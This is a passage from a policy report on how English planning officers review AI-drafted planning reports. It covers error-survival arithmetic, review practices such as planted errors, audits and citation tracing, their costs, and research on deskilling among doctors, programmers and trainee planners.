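The experiments suggest that reviewers catch most errors when they know the facts independently of the draft and checking is easy, but miss many when the draft is their main source. Officers' stake in their own cases probably helps, but I would not expect it to be enough when an officer hasn't seen the site.

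### How many errors survive

A more accurate tool can leave more errors in signed reports if officers check its drafts less carefully. Suppose a council uses a tool to draft 1,000 reports a year, and the drafts contain 50 material errors. The officers don't trust the tool much and catch 80% of the errors, so 10 remain. The council then buys a better tool whose drafts contain only 20 material errors, but the officers have come to trust it and catch 40%, so 12 remain.

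| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Material errors per report | 5% | 2% |
| Share of errors that officers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors in signed reports | 10 | 12 |

The formula is:

surviving errors = reports × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

With the older tool, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 errors remain after review, compared with 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 12 with the better one. Reviewers would have to catch 50% of the better tool's 20 errors for the two totals to be equal.

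The figures are invented, and none of these experiments followed the same reviewers as their tool improved. It is still plausible that reviewers become less careful as a tool gets better. Deelstra argues that a system that is right most of the time is harder to check than one that fails often, because its errors look like everything else it writes. But a tool that made fewer than 10 errors in 1,000 reports would let fewer through than the older one, even if complacent officers caught none of them.

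To use the formula, an office needs the number of reports it writes, the error rate, and the detection rate. It already knows the first. To find the error rate, someone has to assess a random sample of cases from scratch and compare the results with the unedited drafts. To find the detection rate, the office needs a set of errors identified independently of the officers who reviewed the drafts. It can use the errors found in that sample or plant some.

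Small samples give very imprecise estimates. If an audit of 100 drafts finds two with material errors, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%, so the office couldn't tell the older tool from the better one. If officers catch eight of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be between about 19% and 64%. A single council would need years to narrow these ranges, but fifteen councils using the same tool could do it in months by pooling their results. The housing ministry therefore has a good reason to organise the measurement during the PlanAssist trial.

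The formula also treats all errors alike, so an office should count the most harmful ones separately.

### Before the officer reads the draft

The most promising practice is for the officer to visit the site and write down a provisional view before opening the draft. The visit supplies facts that the file lacks, and the note gives the officer something to compare the draft with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less when asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deelstra proposes a version for junior planners, who would analyse one part of a case by hand before seeing the AI summary and then discuss the differences with a supervisor.

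Writing a note before opening the draft doesn't fully solve the problem. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts who had made their own estimates two weeks earlier still gave the AI's figure nearly equal weight. The note can also easily become a formality. An officer in a hurry will type "visited, no concerns" and open the draft, or open the draft on another screen first. Software can keep the draft locked until a note exists, but it can't check whether the officer thought about the note. A specific question would help, such as which neighbouring window the scheme affects most and how badly.

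Withholding the AI's recommendation applies to the later stage of the case. The tool supplies the site history, policies and summaries, and the officer writes the planning balance without seeing a conclusion first. Nobody seems to have tested drafts with the conclusion removed, so the evidence comes from the same research on deciding before seeing the AI's answer.

A tool can reveal its recommendation without stating it. If the draft describes the loss of light as "limited", the officer already knows which recommendation the draft supports, so the tool has to leave out judgements as well. If the tool shows its recommendation after officers enter their own, some will enter "approve", the usual result, every time to get to the next screen.

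### Checks on the draft itself

Asking reviewers to trace each policy citation to its source is clearer than asking them to read carefully, because they know when they have finished. The check is needed because professionals do submit fabricated citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings that contain them, with the number growing each year despite penalties for the lawyers responsible.

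Making the check easy probably matters more than requiring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* likewise reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A draft meets that condition when it shows a policy's wording beside the sentence that relies on it.

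Software can do some of the tracing. On 1,300 legal excerpts with planted errors, the best system that Liu and colleagues tested, using GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models should do better, but an officer who keeps getting false alarms will learn to dismiss the warnings. Officers who do the tracing themselves tend to lapse into clicking the link and ticking the box. In the Hackney case, the policy was quoted accurately but nobody applied it, so the officer should also have to write a line on what the policy means for the site.

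A second reader can catch errors the first missed, but an office can afford one for only some cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though the study did not test the reviewers. If the tool refers only cases where its confidence is low, the second reader will never see the errors it makes with high confidence. It is safer to select cases by features the tool doesn't control, such as a neighbour's objection or a listed building, and to add a few of the remaining cases at random.

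The second reader should start from the file, without seeing the draft or the first officer's conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams too, and a team leader who sees a finished report with a colleague's name on it has two reasons to trust it. When a second reading becomes a formality, it is usually because the leader countersigns a finished report instead of starting from the file.

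Other AI systems can check a draft cheaply. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a single AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes in papers on AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Several AI systems could therefore do much of the proofreading, which would leave the officer more time to look for missing information.

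### Checks on the checking

A manager can plant known mistakes in some drafts and count how many the officers catch. This is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, and it might keep officers alert by making errors less rare, though the trials with doctors used it only to measure. An uncaught planted error could end up in a real decision, so somebody has to keep a list and remove every one before the council issues the permission. Using old cases avoids this danger, but officers who know they are taking a test will read more carefully than usual.

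The exercise is worthless if the planted errors are easy to spot, because officers will catch a misspelt street name nearly every time and the council will report an excellent detection rate. At least half of the planted errors should probably be omissions, such as a highways officer's condition missing from the summary. Managers should not use the scores to discipline anyone, or officers will hunt for planted errors instead of assessing the scheme.

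In a random audit, an auditor assesses a sample of signed reports from scratch, including routine approvals and other cases that nobody complains about. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* offers a model from hospitals. Doctors evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, recording hallucinations, bias, and things wrongly included or left out. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A council could use nearly the same form to audit planning reports.

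An experiment on whether human review catches errors would have to define a material error before it started. *One note in three* (2026) audited three AI products that write clinical notes and found verified failures in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes. On one measure, the gap between the products was 4.5-fold when reviewers applied a strict standard and 1.2-fold when they applied a more lenient one. If a council let its auditor choose the standard, that choice could substantially change the result.

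An audit means little if the auditor reads the report without the documents behind it. The hours allowed often show in advance that this will happen. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes, and that experts then spent 22 hours on checks. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked the themes or a sample. This may well be sensible, but the phrase "expert checks" suggests a more thorough review.

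The last practice is a log of changes, which keeps the unedited draft beside the signed report. PlanAssist already records its own steps, but comparing the two versions shows what the officer changed. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* recommends keeping both the source material and the AI's draft wherever a record may affect someone's rights. Over a year, a log can show that officers keep correcting the same misreading of a policy, and the supplier can then fix it for everyone. It is also the only practice here likely to expose a consistent bias, such as drafts that call the loss of light "limited" in 95 cases out of 100.

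The number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed a draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that doctors corrected names and dosages but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between headings. If managers count edits, planning officers will make edits just to raise the count. More likely, nobody will open the edit log at all. Deelstra uses the term "compliance theater" for a register that nobody reads, contests or revises.

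### What the checks cost

The table gives rough costs for 1,000 householder reports. All the times are assumptions, and a council should replace them with its own.

| Practice | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional view, where visits already happen | 5 minutes on every case | 83 |
| Tracing citations | 10 minutes on every case | 167 |
| Officer writes the balance | 10 minutes on the quarter of cases with a real dispute | 42 |
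| Second reader | 20 minutes on one case in ten | 33 |
| Planted errors | 20 minutes for each of 50 plants | 17 |
| Random audit | 90 minutes on one case in 50 | 30 |
| Reading the log | Two days a year | 15 |

The full set of checks would take about 387 hours. If PlanAssist saved 51 minutes per case, as it might from Lambeth's original starting point, it would free 850 hours, and the checks would use a little under half of that. Correcting the drafts would take more time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a study of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI-drafted replies could add editing work for doctors in some cases.

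If an office had stopped making site visits and each took 45 minutes including travel, restoring them would take 750 hours and cancel most of the saving. An office that wants to save time should cut the citation tracing first, since software is getting good at it, and keep the visits for any case where a neighbour's home is close enough to be harmed.

### When review adds nothing

Review can't help if the reviewer knows nothing that the tool doesn't, has no time to look, or would never reject a draft. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that human involvement tends to lower accuracy where the AI exceeds human expertise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an experiment from 2024 in which fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and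 those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Today's models are far stronger, so the gap on written cases may well be wider now.

The formula for surviving errors omits this harm because it assumes that officers only remove mistakes. Suppose a future tool makes 10 material errors in 1,000 reports. Officers catch four of them but also wrongly change 0.5% of the 990 sound drafts, which adds about five errors. The council ends up with about 11 errors, one more than it would have had without review.

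For some tasks, human review probably adds little already, or soon will. Software compares a form with a drawing more reliably than a tired officer does, and an officer who measures everything again will add little except delay. An office can test this by counting errors before and after review in a random sample of cases. Where review doesn't lower the count, the office should drop or redesign that check, and keep auditing in case the tool changes. A separate concern is whether officers who stop doing a task could take it up again.

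This reasoning has two limits in planning. First, a tool can outperform the reviewer only on the evidence it has, so a model that reasons perfectly from a file that omits the kitchen window will still get the case wrong. Second, those written medical cases contained everything a doctor needed, which favours the machine.

An error rate also cannot establish that a tool weighs benefits and harms better than an officer does, because "more accurate" has no clear meaning for the planning balance. A planning office could reasonably stop checking the measurements and still require the officer to decide how much weight to give each benefit and harm.

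## Surveys and learning studies on planners' skills

Officers can catch errors in AI drafts only if they have the ability and the time. Surveys show what planners expect from the tools and how short-staffed their offices are, but they don't measure skill. The measurements of skill come from studies of doctors, programmers and students who worked with AI and then without it.

### What Finnish planners expected

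Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025) surveyed planners in Finland in April and May 2024 for *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then discuss where they agree. The team invited all 53 municipalities with more than 20,000 residents and received 34 responses from 16 of them. Thirteen people joined the discussion, and ten completed a final questionnaire.

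The questions were about participatory planning, the part of the job that involves residents. Nearly all respondents (97%) agreed that AI could help planners analyse what residents tell them, but only about half thought it could help local decision-makers make informed decisions on plans. Most were partly guessing, since 78% had never used AI in participatory planning and 42% had never used it at all.

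Drafting content for plan documents was among the most common suggestions for using generative AI, but a few responses listed writing the text of plan reports as an inappropriate use. The two views may come from different people, or from people who would accept a rough draft but not a finished report. Unintentional errors were by far the most common fear and the only risk of generative AI that came up in more than half of responses. An effect on planners' own thinking, the item closest to deskilling, came up in at most a quarter of responses, or about eight.

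Planners who knew more about AI named more uses and more risks for it, though the sample was too small for a statistical test. In the discussion, participants also liked the idea of AI reviewing a planner's own work. This reverses the roles in PlanAssist, where the software writes and the officer reviews, so the planner would still get all the practice of writing.

### What English authorities intend

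The RTPI surveyed 65 planning authorities and 2,217 members working in England for its 2025 *State of the Profession* report. It found that 73.9% of the authorities intended to use specialist digital planning tools or AI. The question also covered ordinary planning software, so this figure can't be read as support for AI in particular.

When the survey asked authorities how they would use such tools, 26.7% mentioned public engagement, 24.4% validation, 17.8% administrative tasks and only 8.9% report writing. These percentages fit a total of 45 answers, which would mean four authorities mentioned report writing. The share is probably higher now, because the survey came before the PlanAssist trial.

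Some authorities hoped to free up officers' time, while one wanted to "plug staffing gaps". These aims can conflict, because an authority must keep its current officers to give them more time, and covering an empty post uses up the time the tool saves.

Survey answers like these have limits that a bigger sample would not remove. Planners who intend to use AI may not do so, and others may use it without saying so or without knowing that a familiar program now contains it. People with strong views are more likely to reply. More than half of the RTPI's respondents had at least 21 years' experience, so the survey provides little evidence about the trainees whom deskilling would affect most. Planners also can't easily report on their own skill, since someone who no longer notices missing windows is unaware of having lost that ability.

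Usage records avoid some of these problems. Deelstra cites a study in which Anthropic estimated that AI could in theory speed up 94.3% of tasks in business and finance, but found from usage data that it covered only 28.4%. The figures are mostly American and don't separate planners from other workers. A planning authority could produce better figures from its own software by recording how many drafts each officer opened and how long each draft stayed open before the officer signed it.

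### Staffing and the time to check

Every source on council staffing describes a shortage, but they measure different things. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the trade union UNISON found one in ten council planning posts in England vacant. In August 2026, the Home Builders Federation, the housebuilders' trade body, reported a larger shortfall. Its freedom of information requests to councils in England and Wales showed that they had 80% of the staff they would have at full capacity. The average department had just under 36 people instead of 44.

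Counting only vacancies would understate that gap, because a third of the councils weren't advertising any posts. The Federation's members want faster decisions, so it has an interest in showing a large gap, as a union does. It also seems to have calculated its national shortfall of 2,660 planners by multiplying the average shortfall by the number of councils, which is reliable only if the councils that replied resemble those that didn't.

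Planning authorities' staffing problems have eased but remain common. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 79% of authorities had trouble recruiting and 93% reported skills gaps, according to the Institute of Historic Building Conservation. Waterhouse (2026), in *Planning Capacity & Capability overview*, reports that 44% had trouble keeping staff. Older figures in the Local Government Association's *Local Government Town Planning Workforce Strategy and Action Plan* were 91% for recruitment and 72% for retention. MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026) found that departments were larger on average and that retention problems had eased somewhat further. Recruitment problems were still widespread, especially for specialist and senior posts.

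The Federation also found that departments had grown by an average of 0.85 of a person in a year, yet its estimate of the shortage rose from 2,200 to 2,660. This could happen if the work grew faster than the staff. The figures imply that the total number of staff an average council thinks it needs rose by more than two, although different councils may have replied each year.

Staff shortages make careful checking difficult. Two-thirds of public-sector respondents told the RTPI that their team frequently or always lacked the capacity to meet demand, compared with 31% in the private sector. Principal planner and team leader posts are the hardest to fill, with 96.9% of authorities reporting difficulty. People in these posts would countersign reports and teach juniors. More than half of the councils that responded to the Federation used agency workers, some of whom stay only a few weeks. An agency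 planner may be able to trace a citation but is unlikely to know about recent local changes, such as when a tree shown in a photograph has since blown down.

The shortage is also the best argument for the tools. Officers with too many cases already paste reports together in a hurry, tired at the end of the day, so AI drafts should be compared with those reports.

### What simple cases teach

The worry about deskilling starts with how planners learn. New officers begin with cases like the family's rear extension, where they learn to compare a drawing with the real site, find the one useful line in an angry letter, and decide what "unacceptable" means for a particular kitchen. They also learn from their mistakes, when a team leader asks about the window or an inspector allows an appeal. A scheme for 200 homes requires the same abilities, used many times over and with more money at stake.

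Software developers tend to automate these simple cases first because they are numerous and similar, and PlanAssist began with them. Planners are left to handle complex cases and review drafts, and both tasks seem to require skills that planners used to build on simple cases. An officer who has never assessed a loss of light from scratch has little basis for judging a draft that calls the loss "limited".

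If this is right, the damage will take years to appear. Early results will look good because today's officers learned without the tool and can catch its mistakes. The Local Government Association's strategy reports that 32% of planners were over 50 and only 16% under 30. As the older group retires, more of the planners reviewing drafts will never have written their own.

The deskilling argument is weak where it claims that simple cases are good training, because much of the work in them teaches very little. Typing a fortieth site history does not make a trainee a better planner, and skipping that work might let them reach difficult cases sooner. The argument still holds if the tool takes over the reasoning as well as the typing, as PlanAssist does when it drafts the rationale and recommends a decision.

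The argument also depends on the assumption that people learn less from checking an answer than from producing one. A trainee who visits the site and questions a draft might learn as much as one who writes a draft from scratch, and might see three times as many cases. Researchers can test this central assumption, unlike most of the dispute about professional judgement.

### Where the saved time goes

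The government expects PlanAssist to leave officers more time for complex work. If this works as hoped, officers will use the time they once spent drafting for site visits, negotiation and harder cases, and will practise judgement more than before.

The reply makes sense for an individual case but looks weaker for a whole department. Saving 51 minutes on the family's extension, as Lambeth might, would free enough time for a site visit. But at 51 minutes a case, an average council would save less than a quarter of one full-time job a year, when it is short of about eight people. That would fill around 3% of the gap, or around 7% if the average case originally took four hours. The department will probably spend the time on its queue, which is reasonable given how long applicants have waited, but this wouldn't improve anyone's judgement.

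Abuse also makes negotiation difficult. In the RTPI's survey, 72.4% of public-sector planners had experienced it in person or online. One private-sector planner understood why some council officers were reluctant to "answer the phone or meet the public anymore". Officers with free time may well choose to work on another file rather than have a difficult call with the neighbours.

Councils could find out where the time went from records that most of them could keep easily:

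| What to count, before and after | If time goes to better work | If it goes to volume |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits per 100 cases | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Share of schemes amended after talks with the officer | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Cases per officer | Roughly flat | Rises |
| Hours on each major application | Rises | Flat |
| Posts left unfilled | Flat or falls | Rises |

No single row is conclusive. Schemes might need fewer amendments because applicants now submit better ones, and a council might leave posts empty because its budget fell. The 12 councils are joining the trial in three groups, which makes it easier to separate the tool's effects from other causes, because budget cuts would affect councils with and without the tool. But the counts need to start before the tool arrives, and it is too late for that at the three councils in the first phase.

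### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Zhou (2025) reviews the study, by Budzyń and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

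The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every 100, with a confidence interval from about two to about eleven.

The study doesn't prove that the software caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the periods, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

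A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
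|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The study designs may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked unaided while they were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. This is less reassuring for planning than for a hospital considering switching the software off, because an authority that adopts PlanAssist will keep it. Its officers will move between assisted householder cases and unassisted larger ones in the same week, much as the Polish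 doctors did.

The Norwegian result for beginners is also ambiguous. By the last phase they had been in the study for nearly two years on average and might have improved with practice anyway, so a flat result could mean they lost some learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. A smaller Polish study, with only six doctors, is more positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without such software and found that the software improved the quality of their later work.

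The software in these studies draws a box around a spot, and the doctor then looks and decides. Beginners learn where to look from each box. A draft planning report that says "the loss of light would be limited" gives the trainee the conclusion without showing where to look, so the good results for beginners may not carry over to planning.

### Programmers and students

Learning to program is closer to learning to plan from documents, because both involve applying unfamiliar rules to a particular problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, of how AI assistance affects learning to program. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with a programming library new to all of them, then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower. Anthropic describes this as a difference of nearly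 two letter grades on ideas the engineers had used a few minutes earlier. The assistant saved them little time. Anthropic sells such assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and stronger engineers may ask better questions.

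By contrast, another randomised trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it and kept a smaller advantage a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such studies, puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. When students who broke the test's rules are excluded, the estimated gain ranges from 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them. Here too, the benefit went mainly to students who asked for explanations, and those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

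The same comparison describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate results but then harmed their unaided work, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Whether AI help improves or harms skill therefore seems to depend on whether the learner still does the thinking. This explanation fits both results better than any general claim that AI makes people more or less skilled, but no one can be confident of it until researchers randomly assign people to receive hints or solutions.

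In a smaller study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, at one stage with the option of AI help. Working alone afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. More importantly for offices, people's results with AI consistently overstated what they could then do alone. A team leader who reads a trainee's polished AI-assisted reports is therefore likely to overestimate how ready the trainee is for hard cases.

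In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. On one task, the AI group took about half as long. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of the 29 with it. At a later test, 12 students in the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with one in the other group. A planning officer who signs a report may have to explain it to a judge a year later. In the Hackney case, the officer couldn't remember what she had believed about the 45-degree rule, even though she had written the report herself.

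The experiments with architecture and landscape students, which mostly rated the designs they produced, don't show what those students could design unaided afterwards. The evidence on skill therefore has to come from other fields, and the fit varies:

| Evidence | Like a planning office | Unlike a planning office |
|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors in Zhou's review | Experienced people who use AI on some cases and not on others | They search a moving image for minutes, with no documents to consult |
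| Pedersen and colleagues | Real work over several years, with beginners and experts | The tool marks a place to look and recommends nothing |
| Shen and Tamkin | Junior professionals learn unfamiliar rules from a real task | The quiz came within minutes and had right answers |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | People study material, as a trainee studies policy | They were trying to learn, while an officer is trying to clear a file |

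The difference in the last row probably matters most. Unlike a student preparing for a test, a trainee with 20 open files has a reason to ask the AI for a finished paragraph instead of an explanation. Office use is therefore likely to resemble the bad cases in these studies more than the good ones, unless someone arranges it differently. None of the studies followed people for the years it takes to become a good planner, so they don't show how large the eventual loss would be.

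### Which skills gain value

The ability to write a fluent site description is worth less when software can do it in seconds. Several other abilities are probably worth more, but this is an inference from what the tools do badly, and no survey here has measured it.

Framing a brief is one of these skills, because a layout generator supplies whatever share of parkland the user requests, sensible or not. Questions for a language model need the same care. A planner who asks "Does the extension comply with the policy on light?" tends to get a confident paragraph. Asking "Which neighbouring window would it affect most, and what does the file not tell us about it?" is more likely to produce a list of things to find out, but only a person who already knows that windows matter would ask it.

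Verification also changes as software takes over tracing citations, leaving the officer to decide whether a real policy applies to the site. That takes knowledge of the subject, and the profession has large gaps in it. The Local Government Association's strategy lists the skills that councils lacked in the ministry's 2023 survey, with ecology and biodiversity (72%) and masterplanning and design codes (62%) at the top. One planner told the RTPI that officers used to combine the work of specialists but that "we often now have to be that specialist as well". Officers who know nothing about bats will be the most tempted to use an AI summary of bat surveys, though they are the least able to see what is wrong with it.

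A tool can suggest moving a side window, but someone has to persuade the applicant to do it and the neighbours to accept it. In the RTPI's survey, 21.2% of members reported a gap in negotiation and mediation. The largest specialist gap was in digital skills, data and mapping, at 47.3%. Training budgets will tend to favour digital skills, particularly when a new tool comes with a course. That could be a mistake, since talking to neighbours won't get easier the way using the software will.

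Local memory is harder to teach. Deelstra imagines a coordinator reading 847 responses to a consultation. One seems neutral, but the coordinator recognises that it comes from a community group that made the same objection three years earlier and never got an answer. Software that reads only the letter will classify it as mild. Deelstra points out that AI could retrieve this history if the office had recorded it, but most offices haven't. According to the Home Builders Federation, 11% of council planning staff leave each year, and they take much of this knowledge with them.

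### How training could protect judgement

The simplest way to protect trainees' skills is to have them write some reports without AI. Suppose a trainee handles 200 householder cases a year and writes 40 of the reports unaided. If the tool saves 51 minutes per report, writing these without it would take an extra 34 hours. Half an hour with a supervisor on each report would add 20 hours for each of them. The trainee would spend about a week and a half a year on this in total, which is little time compared with other professional training.

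The choice of cases matters more than the number. A trainee would learn little from forty uncontested loft conversions. The cases a trainee handles without the tool should include extensions that drew objections, with a site visit for each, and a few refusals. The tool's draft becomes useful once the trainee has reached a conclusion, because each difference between the two can then be discussed. Sometimes the draft will be right, and the trainee learns from that too.

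For the remaining cases, an authority could set up the tool to give trainees hints. It would flag that the 45-degree rule applies and that the file doesn't give the window's position, then leave the calculation and conclusion to the trainee. This copies what seemed to work in the learning studies and resembles the box on the endoscopist's screen. The Finnish planners' idea of AI as a reviewer also fits here, with the trainee writing the report and the software checking it for missing constraints and misquoted policies.

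Councils are short of people to supervise trainee planners. The Local Government Association found that a lack of time to mentor apprentices was a common reason for not taking them on, and councils can't fill the senior posts whose holders would do the mentoring. The supply of trainees is also at risk, because since January 2026 the government has mostly stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21. The RTPI cites an official estimate that only 17% of current apprentices on the chartered planner course would still qualify for funding, and about 70% of the current apprentices work in local government. If ministers want the time that PlanAssist saves to build judgement, using it for mentoring would be more reliable than hoping that officers visit more sites.

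Authorities also need a way to tell whether the training worked, and AI-assisted reports won't show it. Before signing drafts alone, a trainee could spend an afternoon assessing an old file without AI, after a supervisor has removed one important fact from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025, offers some support for unaided tests. Ordinary users improved more slowly if their practice followed a pattern that the study associates with AI use, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. The data are observational, and elite programmers differ from other people in many ways, so this shows only that two people with similar AI-assisted work can have very different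 skills.

The PlanAssist councils could run a better test on planners themselves. They could randomly assign new trainees to start with either full drafts or hints, then have them all assess the same files unaided after a year. Fifteen councils might have only about 30 trainees, enough to detect a large difference but not a modest one. If the government offers the tool to every council by the end of 2027, trainees who have learned without it will soon be hard to find.

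Experienced officers need practice too, since the decline in the Polish study was among doctors with decades of experience. The random audit of signed reports could provide that practice at no extra cost if officers took turns as the auditor, because each would regularly have to start from a site and a file without a draft.
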